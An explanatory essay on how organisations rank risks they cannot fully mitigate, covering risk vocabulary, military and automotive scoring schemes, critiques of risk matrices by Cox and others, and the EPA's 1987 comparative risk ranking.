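# How organisations rank risks they cannot fully mitigate and escalate unfunded mitigations

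## Why some risks are left only partly mitigated

Risk management is the work of finding out what could go wrong in an organisation's activities and deciding what to do about it. Government departments, armed forces, space agencies, hospitals and power companies all do it, and the companies that develop the most advanced AI systems have more recently started to. All of them know of more risks than they can remove, so much of the work is choosing which to deal with first, knowingly accepting some of the rest, and asking somebody with more money or authority for help.

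The field's vocabulary is fairly settled, though professions differ over some terms. The example of a primary school with a leaking roof above its main corridor is enough to introduce the vocabulary.

### The vocabulary

A *hazard* is a thing or condition that could cause harm. *Five steps to risk assessment*, a leaflet from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), lists chemicals, ladders and an open drawer among its examples. In the school, the hazard is the puddle on the corridor floor.

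A *risk* is a possible harm together with how likely and how severe it is. A child may slip on the puddle, perhaps once a term, and will probably get a bruise but could break a wrist. People use "hazard" and "risk" interchangeably in everyday speech, but the difference matters when someone deals with the puddle. *Understanding risk assessment*, a beginner's guide from Britain's Institution of Occupational Safety and Health (IOSH), also uses the example of a wet floor. Blocking off the floor makes a slip less likely but leaves the water there, while cleaning up the spill removes both the hazard and the risk.

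Some official definitions are wider. The British government's handbook for its own departments, *The Orange Book Management of Risk*, last updated in June 2025, defines risk as "the effect of uncertainty on objectives". This covers good outcomes as well as bad ones, and budget overruns as well as injuries. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard for military systems that engineers usually call MIL-STD-882E, defines risk more narrowly, by the severity of a mishap and the probability that it will happen. The narrower definition is the useful one when the question is who might get hurt.

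A *mitigation* is a measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe. The military standard ranks mitigations from most to least effective. The most effective is a design that removes the hazard, which for the school means mending the roof. Next come design changes that make a mishap rarer or milder (a non-slip floor), then engineered devices that interrupt an accident as it happens (a handrail), then warning devices (an alarm that sounds when water reaches the floor). Last come signs, procedures, training and protective equipment, which include the yellow cone and the instruction to walk slowly. For hazards that could kill or permanently disable someone, the standard advises against relying only on this last group. But a cone costs a few pounds and a roof costs tens of thousands, so an organisation that is short of money tends to use the least effective measures. A "partly mitigated"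 risk is very often one where these measures are in place but the hazard remains.

*Residual risk* is the risk that remains after the mitigations actually in place. With a warning cone on a wet floor, for example, fewer children slip, but some still will. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines it as the "portion of risk remaining after security measures have been applied". Risk estimates can also include mitigations that are only planned. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)*, American guidance by Quinn, Chua and colleagues (2025), tells analysts to take account of planned controls as well as existing ones when they estimate a risk. If a planned control is never funded, the estimate assumes protection that does not exist. The US military standard avoids this problem by keeping separate figures for initial risk at the first assessment, event risk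 for a particular configuration during a particular test or use, and target risk, which is the level a programme manager plans to reach. According to 2012 conference slides from the NDIA, the American defence industry's association, the standard dropped the term "residual risk" because of a Pentagon policy on when somebody must accept a risk.

An *unfunded mitigation* is a measure that the organisation judges necessary or worthwhile but has allotted no money, staff or (for an AI developer) computing power to carry out. The school's roof repair is an example. Rubber matting in every room would not be one if the head teacher had considered it and reasonably decided that preventing a few more bruises was not worth the price. Some risk remains in both cases, but the school has a reason to ask for money only for the roof.

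A *risk register* is the list in which an organisation records its risks, their ranking, their owners and the state of their mitigations. The school's might be a spreadsheet that the site manager keeps. Quinn and colleagues recommend that each entry spell out cause and effect, and give "I'm worried about floods" as an example of an entry nobody can analyse. The school's entry should therefore record that rain comes through the roof above the main corridor, that the floor is then wet at break time, and that a child may slip and break a bone.

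An *acceptance authority* is the person or body entitled to accept a residual risk. The head can probably keep the corridor open with a cone by the puddle, but if a surveyor reports that the ceiling could come down, the decision belongs to the council that owns the building. The military standard defines acceptable risk as risk that the appropriate authority "is willing to accept without additional mitigation". By this definition, whether the risk is acceptable depends on a decision by someone with the standing to make it, not on the puddle alone.

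*Escalation* means passing a risk, or a request for resources, to a higher authority for decision, as when a head teacher writes to the council about the school roof. Well-run organisations set criteria for this, so that it doesn't depend on how worried one person is. NASA's risk management rules, *NPR 8000.4C*, require each unit to agree thresholds in advance with the unit above it and to pass up any decision that crosses one. North Carolina State University's summary of the Orange Book calls these "trigger points". For a school, a trigger might be any repair above £5,000 or any defect in a ceiling.

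### Four reasons a wanted fix does not happen

Organisations commonly leave a known hazard only partly mitigated for one of four reasons: the fix costs more than the budget allows, no fix exists yet, the fix needs someone else to act, or the fix would stop the activity. It is useful to separate these reasons because each calls for a different request. NASA's rules include some of the same reasons. For instance, a unit sends a decision upward when it lacks the resources or authority to manage a risk itself, and risks reach the top of the agency because they need additional resources or coordination with other organisations.

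Lack of money is the simplest reason. For example, a school needs a £40,000 roof repair but has only £10,000 for the year. Money is the only obstacle, since roofers know how to do the work, the council would allow it, and lessons could continue in the hall. A good funding request gives the price, the risk now, the risk after the repair, and what the school has already given up to find its own share. But "we cannot afford it" can mean either that nobody could raise the sum or that the organisation has the money and prefers to spend it on something else. The council is entitled to ask how the school has spent its money, because a school that spent £35,000 on a new sports pitch last summer is in a different position from one that spent it on teachers, even if their balances this year are identical.

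Some risks are only partly mitigated because nobody knows how to remove the rest. Nobody can predict an earthquake days ahead, so a school in an earthquake zone can strengthen its walls and practise drills, but no amount of money would let it send the children home the day before. The useful request here is for research, which is harder to get funded because the funder is promised no result and the benefit goes to every school. The organisation also needs to decide what to do until the research succeeds, if it ever does. NASA's rules help prevent such risks from being neglected. Managers who put a risk under "watch" must name the events, dates or milestones that will make them look at it again. They must also document any "research", which in NASA's sense means getting the information needed for a decision.

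The third obstacle is that someone else controls the hazard or the fix. For example, cars speed past a school, and the parents' association has raised enough for a pedestrian crossing, but the school cannot build one because it does not own the road. The Orange Book tells departments to identify risks whether or not they directly control the sources, so the speeding traffic still belongs in the school's risk register. The school needs the highway authority to act, or the council to bring the school and the authority together.

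The same obstacle is harder to overcome when every organisation could act but would lose business by acting alone. If several coach firms compete for the school's contract, a firm that fits seat belts throughout its fleet has to charge more and may lose the work to one that does not. Each firm might still prefer that all coaches had belts. A grant to one firm helps only that firm's passengers. Getting belts into every coach means asking for a law that binds all the firms, which only a government can pass.

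Other hazards are part of the activity itself. Lifeguards, shallow water and small groups greatly reduce the risk of drowning in swimming lessons, but only ending the lessons would remove it entirely. Once those precautions are in place, the school faces the first option on the Orange Book's list of responses, avoiding the risk "by deciding not to start or continue with the activity". It must ask whether the lessons may go on with the remaining danger or must stop. Unlike the other requests, this one can reasonably be refused. It should go to somebody other than the swimming teacher, who may be the best judge of the danger but has an obvious stake in the lessons continuing. Milder forms of the problem are common. For example, locking the side gate keeps strangers out but also blocks a way out in a fire. The Orange Book also warns that a control can introduce new risks that somebody then has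 to manage.

These reasons overlap and can change. Once a laboratory finds a fix, the obstacle may become a lack of money. A crossing that the highway authority agrees to in principle may then wait three years for funds. Identifying the wrong obstacle can waste a funding request. If the school asks the council for money for the crossing, it may get the money, but the road will stay just as dangerous until the highway authority agrees to the work. Whoever fills in the register should therefore record which obstacle applies, as well as that the fix has not happened.

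Insurance can get around all four when the loss is financial, but it doesn't prevent physical harm. The Orange Book lists sharing a risk, for example through a commercial contract, among the legitimate responses. In the corridor, insurance would pay the claim after the child slipped and broke a wrist, but it wouldn't make the slip any less likely.

### The five steps

The process for handling these risks has five steps: rank the hazards, divide the budget, record the shortfall, accept or refuse the residual risk, and ask higher levels of the organisation for what is missing. Published frameworks divide the process differently but share the same logic. The military standard has eight elements, and Quinn and colleagues find a broadly similar sequence in the main international and American frameworks, from establishing the context to responding to changes over time.

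Organisations start by ranking their risks because their resources are limited, which is the reason Quinn and colleagues give for sorting a risk register by importance. Most use a risk matrix, a grid that turns a likelihood category and a severity category into a priority. A school might rank loose ceiling plaster in the hall first, then the corridor roof, then a broken fence by the car park.

Dividing the budget takes more judgement than working down that list until the money runs out. Fixing the plaster costs £7,000, which leaves £3,000. The roof ranks next, but £3,000 would not pay for any useful part of the repair, while the fence, ranked third, costs £2,500. A sensible head therefore fixes the plaster and the fence, and only puts out a cone for the roof, the second-worst hazard in the building. People outside the organisation often find this baffling, which is a good reason for the next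 step.

A school that puts out a cone because it cannot afford to repair its roof records the shortfall by listing the repair as well as the cone. Under the Orange Book, a plan for treating a risk should include, among other things, the proposed actions, the people accountable for them, the resources required and the expected dates. An unfunded mitigation has an action and a price but no date, and it is honest to leave the date blank. Entering next April just to complete the form can lead the school to believe that the repair is being dealt with.

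Next, somebody accepts or refuses the residual risk. The military standard requires this decision before people are exposed to a known hazard, which in the school means before the first wet break time. Refusing has to be a real option, and in the school it would mean closing the corridor and sending three hundred children round by the playground. People can also accept risk without noticing. NASA's rules treat a decision to proceed to a project's next phase as formal acceptance of all the risk accumulated so far, even if nobody described it that way, and they require managers to track the combined effect of the risks they have accepted. A head who accepts twenty small risks one at a time may have accepted a large risk overall.

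Escalation comes last in the list of options, but NASA's procedure shows a problem with that order. Its managers must give each risk exactly one status: accept, mitigate, close, watch or research. They pass the decision to the next level only if none of these will do. This keeps the database tidy, but if a school asks its council to fix a wet corridor, children still walk along it every day while the request is pending, so someone is bearing the risk in the meantime, whatever status is recorded. This is a reason to decide on acceptance first, at least for a fixed period, and to include that decision in the request.

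When a decision moves up at NASA, the higher unit reassesses the risk against its own requirements and priorities. The same happens when a school escalates a risk to its council. The council may have sixty schools, and the roof that ranked second at one of them may rank fortieth across the borough, behind failing boilers and a bridge, so the head's request may be refused. The roof then returns to the school's register, still without a date, and the head has to decide again whether the corridor stays open. The Orange Book notes that the steps of the process look sequential on paper but are iterative in practice.

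## How hazards are scored by severity and probability

A head teacher can rank three defects by talking them through, but a shipyard can't do that with four thousand entries in its risk register, so large organisations usually score their hazards on a risk matrix. The method is easy to learn, but each rating discards some information, sometimes enough to put the hazards in the wrong order.

### The American military grid

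MIL-STD-882, the US Department of Defense's system safety standard, did much to spread the practice of scoring hazards by severity and probability. The latest edition is the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), which amends the 2012 text. According to *MIL-STD-882E*, a set of Pentagon slides by DeLuca and Vega (2024), the amendment added material on harm to civilians, and a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard and could recommend either revising it or adopting one from outside government.

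Under the 2012 tables, an analyst starts with a mishap that the hazard could cause and gives it a severity category:

- Catastrophic (1) means a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million.
- Critical (2) means a permanent partial disability, injuries that may put three or more people in hospital, reversible but significant environmental damage, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million.
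- Marginal (3) means an injury that costs someone at least a day's work, moderate environmental damage, or a loss of $100,000 to $1 million.
- Negligible (4) means anything smaller.

One qualifying result is enough, so a mishap that would do $50,000 of damage and kill one person is Catastrophic.

The analyst then picks a probability level, from A (Frequent) to E (Improbable). The standard describes each level twice, once for a single item and once for the whole fleet. A Remote mishap, for instance, is unlikely in the life of one item but can reasonably be expected somewhere in the fleet. Suppose a truck has a 1 in 2,000 chance of a brake fire during its working life. The crew of one truck might reasonably ignore that, but an army with 4,000 trucks should expect about two fires.

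Under the standard, good frequency data are generally preferable to verbal descriptions where they exist, and Improbable means less than one in a million. A sixth level, F, is for hazards that no longer exist, so a hazard cannot be moved to F through training, warnings or protective equipment.

The severity number and the probability letter combine into a code such as 2C, which a grid maps to one of four risk levels.

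| Severity | A: Frequent | B: Probable | C: Occasional | D: Remote | E: Improbable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Catastrophic | High | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| 2: Critical | High | High | Serious | Medium | Medium |
| 3: Marginal | Serious | Serious | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| 4: Negligible | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | Low |

Suppose a vehicle's powered hatch can crush a crew member's hand. Losing fingers is a permanent partial disability, so the severity is Critical. If the accident is likely to happen sometime in a vehicle's life, the probability is Occasional, which makes the risk code 2C and the risk level Serious. A sensor that stops the hatch when it meets resistance might reduce the probability to Remote, which would make the code 2D and the level Medium. The severity would stay Critical because the accident would still cause the same injury. The risk level affects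 how senior an official must be to accept the risk.

Eight of the twenty cells are Medium, and they cover hazards as different as one that causes minor bruises every week and one with a less than one in a million chance of killing someone. The Catastrophic category has no upper limit, so a crash that kills one person and an explosion that kills three hundred get the same severity. A hazard that could kill never drops to Low, however rare the accident becomes. Programmes can alter the tables with formal approval, but modest changes would leave most of these features in place.

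For software, analysts combine severity with the amount of control the software has over the hardware, instead of with probability. According to the standard, they cannot estimate the failure rate of a single software function from past data because most software is written for one application. The highest control category is for software that acts on its own and leaves no possibility of safe detection and intervention.

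### The risk priority number, and why carmakers dropped it

Manufacturers often score a third quality, how likely they are to catch a fault before it reaches the customer. They do this in a failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA. A team goes through a product or production process piece by piece and writes down how each piece could fail, what each failure would do to the user, what would cause it and which checks would catch it. According to SAE, the American engineering society, carmakers have used the technique since the late 1960s.

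The team then rates severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10. A 10 for detection means that the checks would probably miss the fault. For decades teams multiplied the three ratings to get a *risk priority number*, or RPN, between 1 and 1,000, and worked on the highest numbers first.

Quality Digest (2020) gives an example of what can go wrong, in which two very different faults both have an RPN of 240. The first has a severity of 10, an occurrence of 8 and a detection rating of 3. It happens often and the factory catches nearly all of it, but any unit that slips through can kill the customer. The second has a severity of 3, an occurrence of 8 and a detection rating of 10. Many units with this fault will reach customers, but the worst result is a minor annoyance.

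The industry knew about this, so under the older method a severity of 9 or 10 required attention whatever the RPN was. But that rule worked around a formula that gave the wrong answer, and the formula had other faults. The ratings are only ranks, so an occurrence of 8 need not mean twice as many failures as an occurrence of 4, and multiplying ranks produces a number with no clear meaning. Multiplication also creates many ties, because the thousand possible combinations of ratings give only 120 different products. Slides by AIAG and VDA (2019), the American and German car industry bodies, use an RPN of 80 as their example of this. Twenty-one combinations give 80, including a deadly fault that the factory almost always catches (10, 8, 1) and a trivial one that it never catches (1, 8, 10).

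Thresholds made the problems with risk priority numbers (RPNs) worse by giving teams a reason to lower their scores. If a company requires action on every RPN of 100 or more, a team facing a score of 100 (5 × 5 × 4) can avoid the work by re-rating occurrence from 5 to 4, which lowers the score to 80. SAE's FMEA standard had already played down RPN thresholds before the car industry's two bodies replaced the RPN altogether.

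The joint AIAG and VDA handbook replaced the earlier method with a table of *action priorities*. According to AIAG (2019), teams using the new method consider severity, occurrence and detection both individually and in combination. A team looks up its three ratings in the table and reads off High, Medium or Low, with severity carrying the most weight, then occurrence, then detection. For a High, the team must either find an improvement or write down why the existing controls are good enough. The *AIAG and VDA-FMEA-Handbook* (VDA QMC, 2023), a white paper from the German association's quality centre, adds that each action needs a responsible person, a deadline and a later check that it worked.

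The table sorts a thousand combinations into three levels, which is fewer outcomes than the RPN had, so the team needs some other way to decide between two items rated High. But a fault that can kill no longer ranks level with a nuisance just because their ratings multiply to the same number. The levels rank only the need for action, whereas an RPN seemed to measure the size of a risk.

### Five hazards on one site

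The effect of scoring on a ranking is easier to see when the true figures are available. The invented site below has five hazards, with losses in millions of pounds. The expected yearly loss is the annual probability multiplied by the loss, which is what the hazard would cost per year on average over many years.

The site's managers score probability and loss from 1 to 4. The boundaries are 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 for probability, and £1 million, £10 million and £100 million for loss. They then multiply the two scores.

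| Hazard | Annual probability | Loss (£m) | Expected yearly loss (£m) | Scores (probability × loss) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Fire | 0.02 | 50 | 1.0 | 3 × 3 | 9 |
| B. Flood | 0.12 | 5 | 0.6 | 4 × 2 | 8 |
| C. Roof failure | 0.02 | 20 | 0.4 | 3 × 3 | 9 |
| D. Power loss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 4 × 1 | 4 |
| E. Chemical release | 0.0005 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 1 × 4 | 4 |

Expected loss ranks the hazards in the order fire, flood, chemical release, roof failure, power loss. The grid ties fire and roof failure for first, puts flood third, and ties chemical release and power loss for last. Of the ten possible pairs of hazards, the grid orders six correctly, ties two, and reverses two by placing roof failure above both flood and chemical release.

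The ties occur because the categories are wide. A £20 million loss and a £50 million loss both score 3. Multiplying the scores reverses the order of flood and roof failure. Each step up either scale represents roughly a tenfold increase, so the scores should be added, which gives 6 for both risks. Their two cells cover the same range of expected losses, from £0.1 million to £10 million a year, so the difference between 8 and 9 is no reason to rank one risk above the other.

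Adding the scores removes that reversal but ties the fire, the flood and the roof failure on 6, and the power loss and the chemical release on 5. The chemical release still ranks below the roof failure, which is wrong. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) describes a related remedy used by drinking-water safety planners in the Canadian province of Alberta. The planners first choose numerical values for the categories, then use the product of those values to place each hazard on the grid.

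### What Cox showed in 2008

Tony Cox, an American risk analyst, examined the mathematics of grids that score hazards by severity and probability in his 2008 article "What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?". Most later criticism of these grids builds on that article.

The article's first result is that a matrix can reliably rank only a few pairs of hazards. It can do so only when every risk that could fall in the higher cell is worse than every risk that could fall in the lower one. In the simplest grid, probability and severity both run from 0 to 1 and are each split at 0.5. The cell where both are high is rated High, the cell where both are low is rated Low, and the other two are rated Medium. Every High risk is at least 0.25 (0.5 × 0.5) and every Low risk is at most 0.25, so the grid always orders those correctly. Medium risks range from 0 to 0.5, so they overlap with both. If hazards are spread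 evenly over the grid, the chance that a random pair contains one High and one Low is only one in eight. Julian Talbot, a risk consultant, quotes Cox's figure for typical matrices as under 10%.

None of the ten pairs at the invented site passes this test. The grid ranked six of them correctly, but only because of where the hazards happened to lie inside their cells. If the fire's severity had been £12 million, its expected loss would have been £0.24 million, the lowest on the list, but it would still have scored 9.

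Cox calls the grouping of very different risks into one category *range compression*. The tie between fire and roof failure is a mild case, since one expected loss is only two and a half times the other.

Reversals are the more surprising result. The project-management blog Eight to Late (2009), which goes through Cox's proof, calls the result "seriously counter-intuitive". A coarse ranking can be backwards as well as vague, which one would not expect. The flood and the roof failure were ranked backwards even though their scores came from exact figures that nobody disputed.

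The article is best known for showing that a matrix can do worse than a coin toss. This can happen when probability and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that severe hazards tend to be rare. Vatanpour and colleagues set out Cox's construction, in which the frequency of each hazard equals a fixed number minus its severity. If that number is 0.75, a hazard with a severity of 0.6 has a frequency of 0.15 and an actual risk of 0.09, and the simple grid rates it Medium. A hazard with a severity of 0.4 has a frequency of 0.35 and a higher actual risk of 0.14, but the grid rates it Low. Medium hazards never exceed a risk of 0.125 and Low hazards never fall below it, so the matrix gets every comparison between Medium and Low wrong, whereas a coin toss would get half of them right.

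The publisher Wolters Kluwer quotes Cox's view that severity and probability may often be negatively correlated, and Vatanpour and colleagues give a good reason to agree. Organisations work hardest on the hazards with the worst consequences, which makes those hazards rare. The invented site has almost perfect negative correlation, from cheap and frequent power cuts to a ruinous chemical release that is very unlikely. Its grid still did better than chance, because managers who broke the two ties by tossing a coin would expect to rank seven pairs in ten correctly. So negative correlation makes the worst case possible but not inevitable. The grid does most damage when the hazards have similar expected losses, because then small differences decide the order.

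Vatanpour and colleagues also tested the claim on real hazards, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996 on twelve infections that a patient might catch from a blood transfusion. The correlation between frequency and severity was −0.81. Range compression was severe, as risk values in the low-risk category ran from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold difference. But the grid did not reverse any rankings. It correctly placed the Epstein-Barr virus, with a value of 90, in a higher category than TT virus, with a value of 3.

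The researchers found a reversal only after generating four extra data points from a curve they had fitted to the real ones. Two of the invented infections, with risk values of 0.21 and 0.50, were rated Medium, while TT virus, with a fitted value of 10, stayed Low. This result strongly supports range compression but only weakly supports the worst case. The test was also lenient, because the researchers assigned the severity values themselves, in tenfold steps from 10 to 100,000, and used them for both the grid and the "true" risk.

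### The petroleum engineers' review

Oil and gas companies rely heavily on risk matrices, but a group of petroleum engineers found no published scientific study showing that the matrices improve decisions. They found several that suggested the opposite, and they found the method's known flaws in papers that used or recommended it. The master's thesis behind their work, *The risk of using risk matrices* (2013), reviewed 30 papers from the Society of Petroleum Engineers and several risk-management standards. JPT, the society's magazine, summarised the resulting paper.

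They also raise problems that Cox doesn't, including that small changes in the category boundaries can change the ranking. *Fatal flaws in risk matrix*, Oil IT Journal's report of a talk by group member Reidar Bratvold, notes that none of the standards bodies mentions this problem. At the invented site, moving one probability boundary from 0.01 to 0.025 lowers the scores of both the fire and the roof failure from 9 to 6. The flood, still on 8, becomes the top priority even though nothing about the site has changed. It would be hard to justify 0.01 as a better boundary than 0.025.

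The direction of the numbering also affects the ranking. Some organisations use 1 for the worst category, as the American military does for severity, and others use 1 for the mildest. If the site's managers reverse both scales, so that 1 is worst and the lowest product ranks first, the flood scores 3 (1 × 3) and moves from third place to first. The other four hazards, including the fire and the power cuts, tie at 4.

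Bratvold also criticises the way risk matrices are drawn. The design writer Edward Tufte calls the degree to which a chart distorts the quantities behind it the "lie factor". Most risk matrices give each category the same width, though each may stand for a quantity five or ten times larger than the last. Oil IT Journal reports that every paper the team examined distorted at least one axis in this way. It puts the number of papers at about 1,300, far more than the 30 in the thesis, and may be counting the results of a wider search. Thirty papers from one profession is a modest sample, but the arithmetic of boundaries and numbering doesn't depend on the sample, and anyone can check it on their own matrix.

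### How people read the grids

A well-made grid helps only if people understand it. In *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) tested that understanding in two online experiments with 2,699 people in Britain. They randomly assigned participants to different presentations of the same flood risks, then asked 18 comparison questions, such as which of two risks a council's work had reduced more. To answer correctly, participants had to understand that each likelihood category was five times as likely as the one before.

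The first experiment, with 1,426 people, compared a standard matrix, a matrix with square cells, a "logarithmic" matrix whose cells grew larger towards the high-risk corner, and a short paragraph of text. Average scores out of 18 were 7.60 for the standard matrix, 7.20 for the square cells, 7.75 for the logarithmic matrix and 7.21 for the text. Only the logarithmic matrix did significantly better than the text, and the difference was tiny.

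The second experiment, with 1,273 people, also varied the scale labels. Half of the participants saw categories numbered 1 to 5, and half saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The average score was 7.61 with the first set of labels and 10.39 with the second, by far the largest effect in either experiment. The effect remained large when the researchers excluded questions whose answers people could read off the second set.

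Nearly all of the improvement came from the numbers, and the shape of the cells added very little. The Winton Centre's *Can you use risk matrices to make rational decisions?*, a leaflet from the Cambridge group behind the study, presents the improvement as a rise from 7 correct answers to 11 with a redesigned matrix. But a standard matrix with the new labels, and with the explanations printed on its axes, scored 10.86, against 11.05 for the redesigned one. Text with the new labels and a separate legend scored 10.91. The grids did have a modest advantage over text on an overall score that included easier questions, such as reading off the likelihood of a single risk.

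These participants were members of the public looking at one or two risks at a time. Professionals working with a crowded matrix might do better or worse. Sutherland and colleagues found that people who already knew risk matrices did comparatively well with standard ones.

The colours in a risk matrix may also distort decisions. Proto, Recchia and colleagues ran two randomised studies in 2023, asking people to choose between risk reductions or to say how much they would pay for them. Participants tended to favour reductions that moved a risk across a colour boundary, even when that option had no advantage. The effect was stronger, or appeared only, among people who were good with numbers, who are also the people most likely to use a risk matrix at work. In their conclusion, reproduced in the blog post *Color and Risk Evaluation*, the researchers call the evidence preliminary and note that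 the effect was inconsistent across levels of impact.

If the effect is real, it would matter at a site like the invented one. Suppose its managers colour a score of 9 red and a score of 6 to 8 amber. One project would cut the annual probability of roof failure from 0.02 to 0.009, which would lower the score to 6, turn the cell amber and save £0.22 million a year in expected losses. Another would cut the annual probability of fire from 0.02 to 0.011 and save £0.45 million a year, but the fire would still score 9 and stay red. A manager who reports progress by colour would therefore report none from the better project.

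The ratings entered into a risk matrix can also be biased. *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications*, a study of weather forecasters in Southeast Asia who use a matrix to issue warnings, found that an event's severity affects how likely they rate it. Anyone who does this counts severity twice, once on each axis.

### Do matrices at least structure the discussion?

Defenders of the risk matrix concede much of this. Julian Talbot (2018) accepts that matrices have many limitations and can mislead when used by people who are inexperienced, biased or pursuing an agenda, but argues that they present complicated data concisely and get timely results in a workshop with a good facilitator. Britain's National Health Service wants a matrix that is simple and gives consistent results when staff from different professions use it. Vatanpour and colleagues confirmed some of Cox's worries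 but don't recommend abandoning the method. They think building a matrix can make people talk about what might go wrong and how ready they are for it.

The claim that risk matrices help organisations focus has some merit, since many would otherwise have no list of risks, or one in the order in which people complained. But there is little evidence that matrices improve behaviour. The petroleum engineers found no study showing better decisions, and Sutherland and colleagues found no clear gain in people's ability to compare risks. Neither measured what a group notices while it fills in a matrix, so workshops may still be useful. If the ranking is wrong, though, a matrix directs attention to the wrong risks, and Cox, in a passage quoted by Wolters Kluwer, calls the assumption that matrices at least focus attention on the worst problems "not necessarily justified".

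The matrix's consistency is also doubtful. The international standard on risk assessment techniques, which Vatanpour and colleagues quote, lists ease of use and rapid ranking as strengths of the matrix. Its listed limitations include subjective use, significant variation between raters, and results that cannot be added up, so no number of low risks equals a medium one.

Talbot also replies that Cox's article used poor examples, with badly defined consequences and no proper descriptions of likelihood. Better definitions help two raters agree, but they can't repair the ranking. The invented site has exact boundaries and figures, and its matrix still reverses two pairs out of ten.

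When data on a hazard are poor, a workshop can write down a range of probabilities just as well as it can choose a category on a matrix. The most serious defence of matrices is that organisations often lack good data, particularly for rare disasters, so a precise figure such as 0.0005 would be a pretence. A range avoids this problem. Suppose the site's engineers know only that the annual probability of the chemical release lies between 0.0001 and 0.003. The expected loss is then between £0.1 million and £3 million a year. At the low end the release is the least of the five hazards, and at the high end it is three times as bad as the fire. Anyone who sees that range will want to find out more about the chemical store before spending money on anything else. On the matrix the release scores either 4 or 8, so it never reaches the top of the list.

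Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, lists 24 problems and recommends fully quantitative methods instead. A compromise is to keep the matrix but draw each hazard as an area that shows the uncertainty. In *Comparing Traditional and Graphical Risk Matrices*, a survey of healthcare professionals, this approach produced systematically different ratings from an ordinary matrix for the same scenarios, especially for probability. The survey had no true values to check the ratings against, so it could not show which were more accurate.

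Expected loss is also an imperfect measure, although Cox's results and the site's "true" order both depend on it. A company that could absorb a £50 million fire might not survive a £1 billion chemical release, so it could reasonably put the release first even though the release's expected loss is half the fire's. In *Further thoughts on the utility of risk matrices* (2013), Ball and Watt object for a similar reason to using the colours of a matrix as decisions. They argue, in the passage that Vatanpour and colleagues quote, that the best use of resources depends on far more than likelihood and consequence. The site's managers would do better to compare the probability, loss and range of uncertainty for each hazard than to argue about whether the release is a 4 or an 8.

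## How governments rank unlike dangers against each other

The managers of the invented site could express the losses from all five hazards in pounds. A government has no such common unit for the dangers on its list, which may include a heatwave that kills a thousand mostly elderly people, an oil spill that ruins an estuary and a cyber attack that stops bank payments for a week.

Suppose one hazard would kill 50 people, and another would kill five and ruin an estuary for twenty years. The second is worse only if the estuary matters more than 45 lives. Better data would improve the estimates but wouldn't answer that question. Officials can put a price on every harm, including deaths, but then whoever sets the prices decides the ranking. They can also rank each kind of harm separately and keep several lists, or ask people to weigh the harms against each other and see how much they agree.

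Likelihoods are hard to compare too. Engineers can estimate how likely a flood is from river records, but a terrorist chooses a target and may switch to another after guards appear at the first.

### Thirty-one problems at the EPA

In 1986 Lee Thomas, the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), asked about 75 of its senior managers and specialists to compare the problems the agency dealt with. The agency published their findings as *Unfinished Business* (1987).

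The staff divided environmental problems into 31 areas, from radon gas in houses to abandoned waste dumps. Four groups then ranked the areas, each on its own kind of harm: cancer, other illness, damage to ecosystems, and "welfare" effects such as soiled buildings and hazy views. The groups considered the risk that remained under the controls then in force, but not the cost of reducing it or qualities the public cares about, such as whether people had chosen to run the risk. Data were limited, so the rankings relied heavily on the participants' judgement.

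Nobody merged the four lists, which would have meant weighing cancers against damage to the environment. Many problems ranked very differently from one list to the next. Indoor radon and workers' exposure to chemicals tied for first on the cancer list, but neither does much harm to ecosystems. Global warming ranked high for ecosystems and welfare but low for health. Only a few problems, including the common air pollutants and ozone depletion, ranked high on most of the lists.

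The staff then compared the rankings with the agency's effort and found that the two matched poorly. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, later reported that officials thought hazardous waste sites posed a relatively low risk, yet the sites received a lot of public attention and federal money. Indoor air pollution and pesticides, which officials thought posed greater risks, received far less. The exercise produced no single figure for the gap, but Congress had renewed the Superfund programme for cleaning up old waste sites only months earlier, with $8.5 billion over five years.

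This was partly because, according to GAO, the EPA drew its authority from a dozen or so statutes with differing philosophies and standards, and had little legal flexibility to set priorities across them. Morgenstern (1987), in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems*, adds political and public pressure, bureaucratic habits and poor data as further reasons. The agency's programmes did match public opinion fairly well. In polls, people were very worried about chemical waste but not very worried about indoor air or global warming.

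EPA staff wrote that the agency's focus on low-ranked problems was "not necessarily inappropriate", because its attention might be what kept some of them low. A well-maintained dam, for example, ranks low because of the maintenance, so a ranking of residual risk can't show where to cut. To decide whether to move a million dollars from waste sites to radon, the EPA would have needed to know how much harm that money would prevent in each place, which the 1987 groups did not estimate.

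William Reilly, the next administrator, asked the agency's outside scientific advisers to review the 1987 comparison. He used the release of their report, EPA's *Reducing Risk* (1990), to start a national debate. EPA Journal (1991) devoted an issue to whether comparative risk should set priorities and whether the science was good enough to do so. The 1987 comparison also became what LSU Law calls a "cudgel" in the fight to require cost-benefit analysis of all environmental protections.

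### Asking a group to do the weighing

The EPA's rankings came from EPA staff, who have no special authority on how much an estuary matters. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, including Granger Morgan and Baruch Fischhoff, spent the following decade developing a ranking method that other people could use. Florig, Morgan and colleagues (2001) describe it in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)*.

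Specialists first define the risks and choose attributes to describe them. These include expected deaths and injuries, the greatest number of deaths in a single event, the delay before harm appears, how well scientists understand the risk, and how much control people have over it. The specialists summarise each risk on a short sheet in the same format. Participants read the sheets and put the risks in order. They also state how much each attribute matters to them, and a formula calculates another ranking from those weights. Each person can then see where the two rankings differ and reconsider. The group discusses the risks and agrees a ranking, and afterwards everybody ranks them once more in private.

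The researchers tested the method on an imaginary middle school, with risks such as bus crashes, infectious disease and lightning. The largest trial used 218 professional risk managers. The managers' two kinds of ranking agreed reasonably well, and participants ended up ranking the risks similarly even when they disagreed about which attributes mattered.

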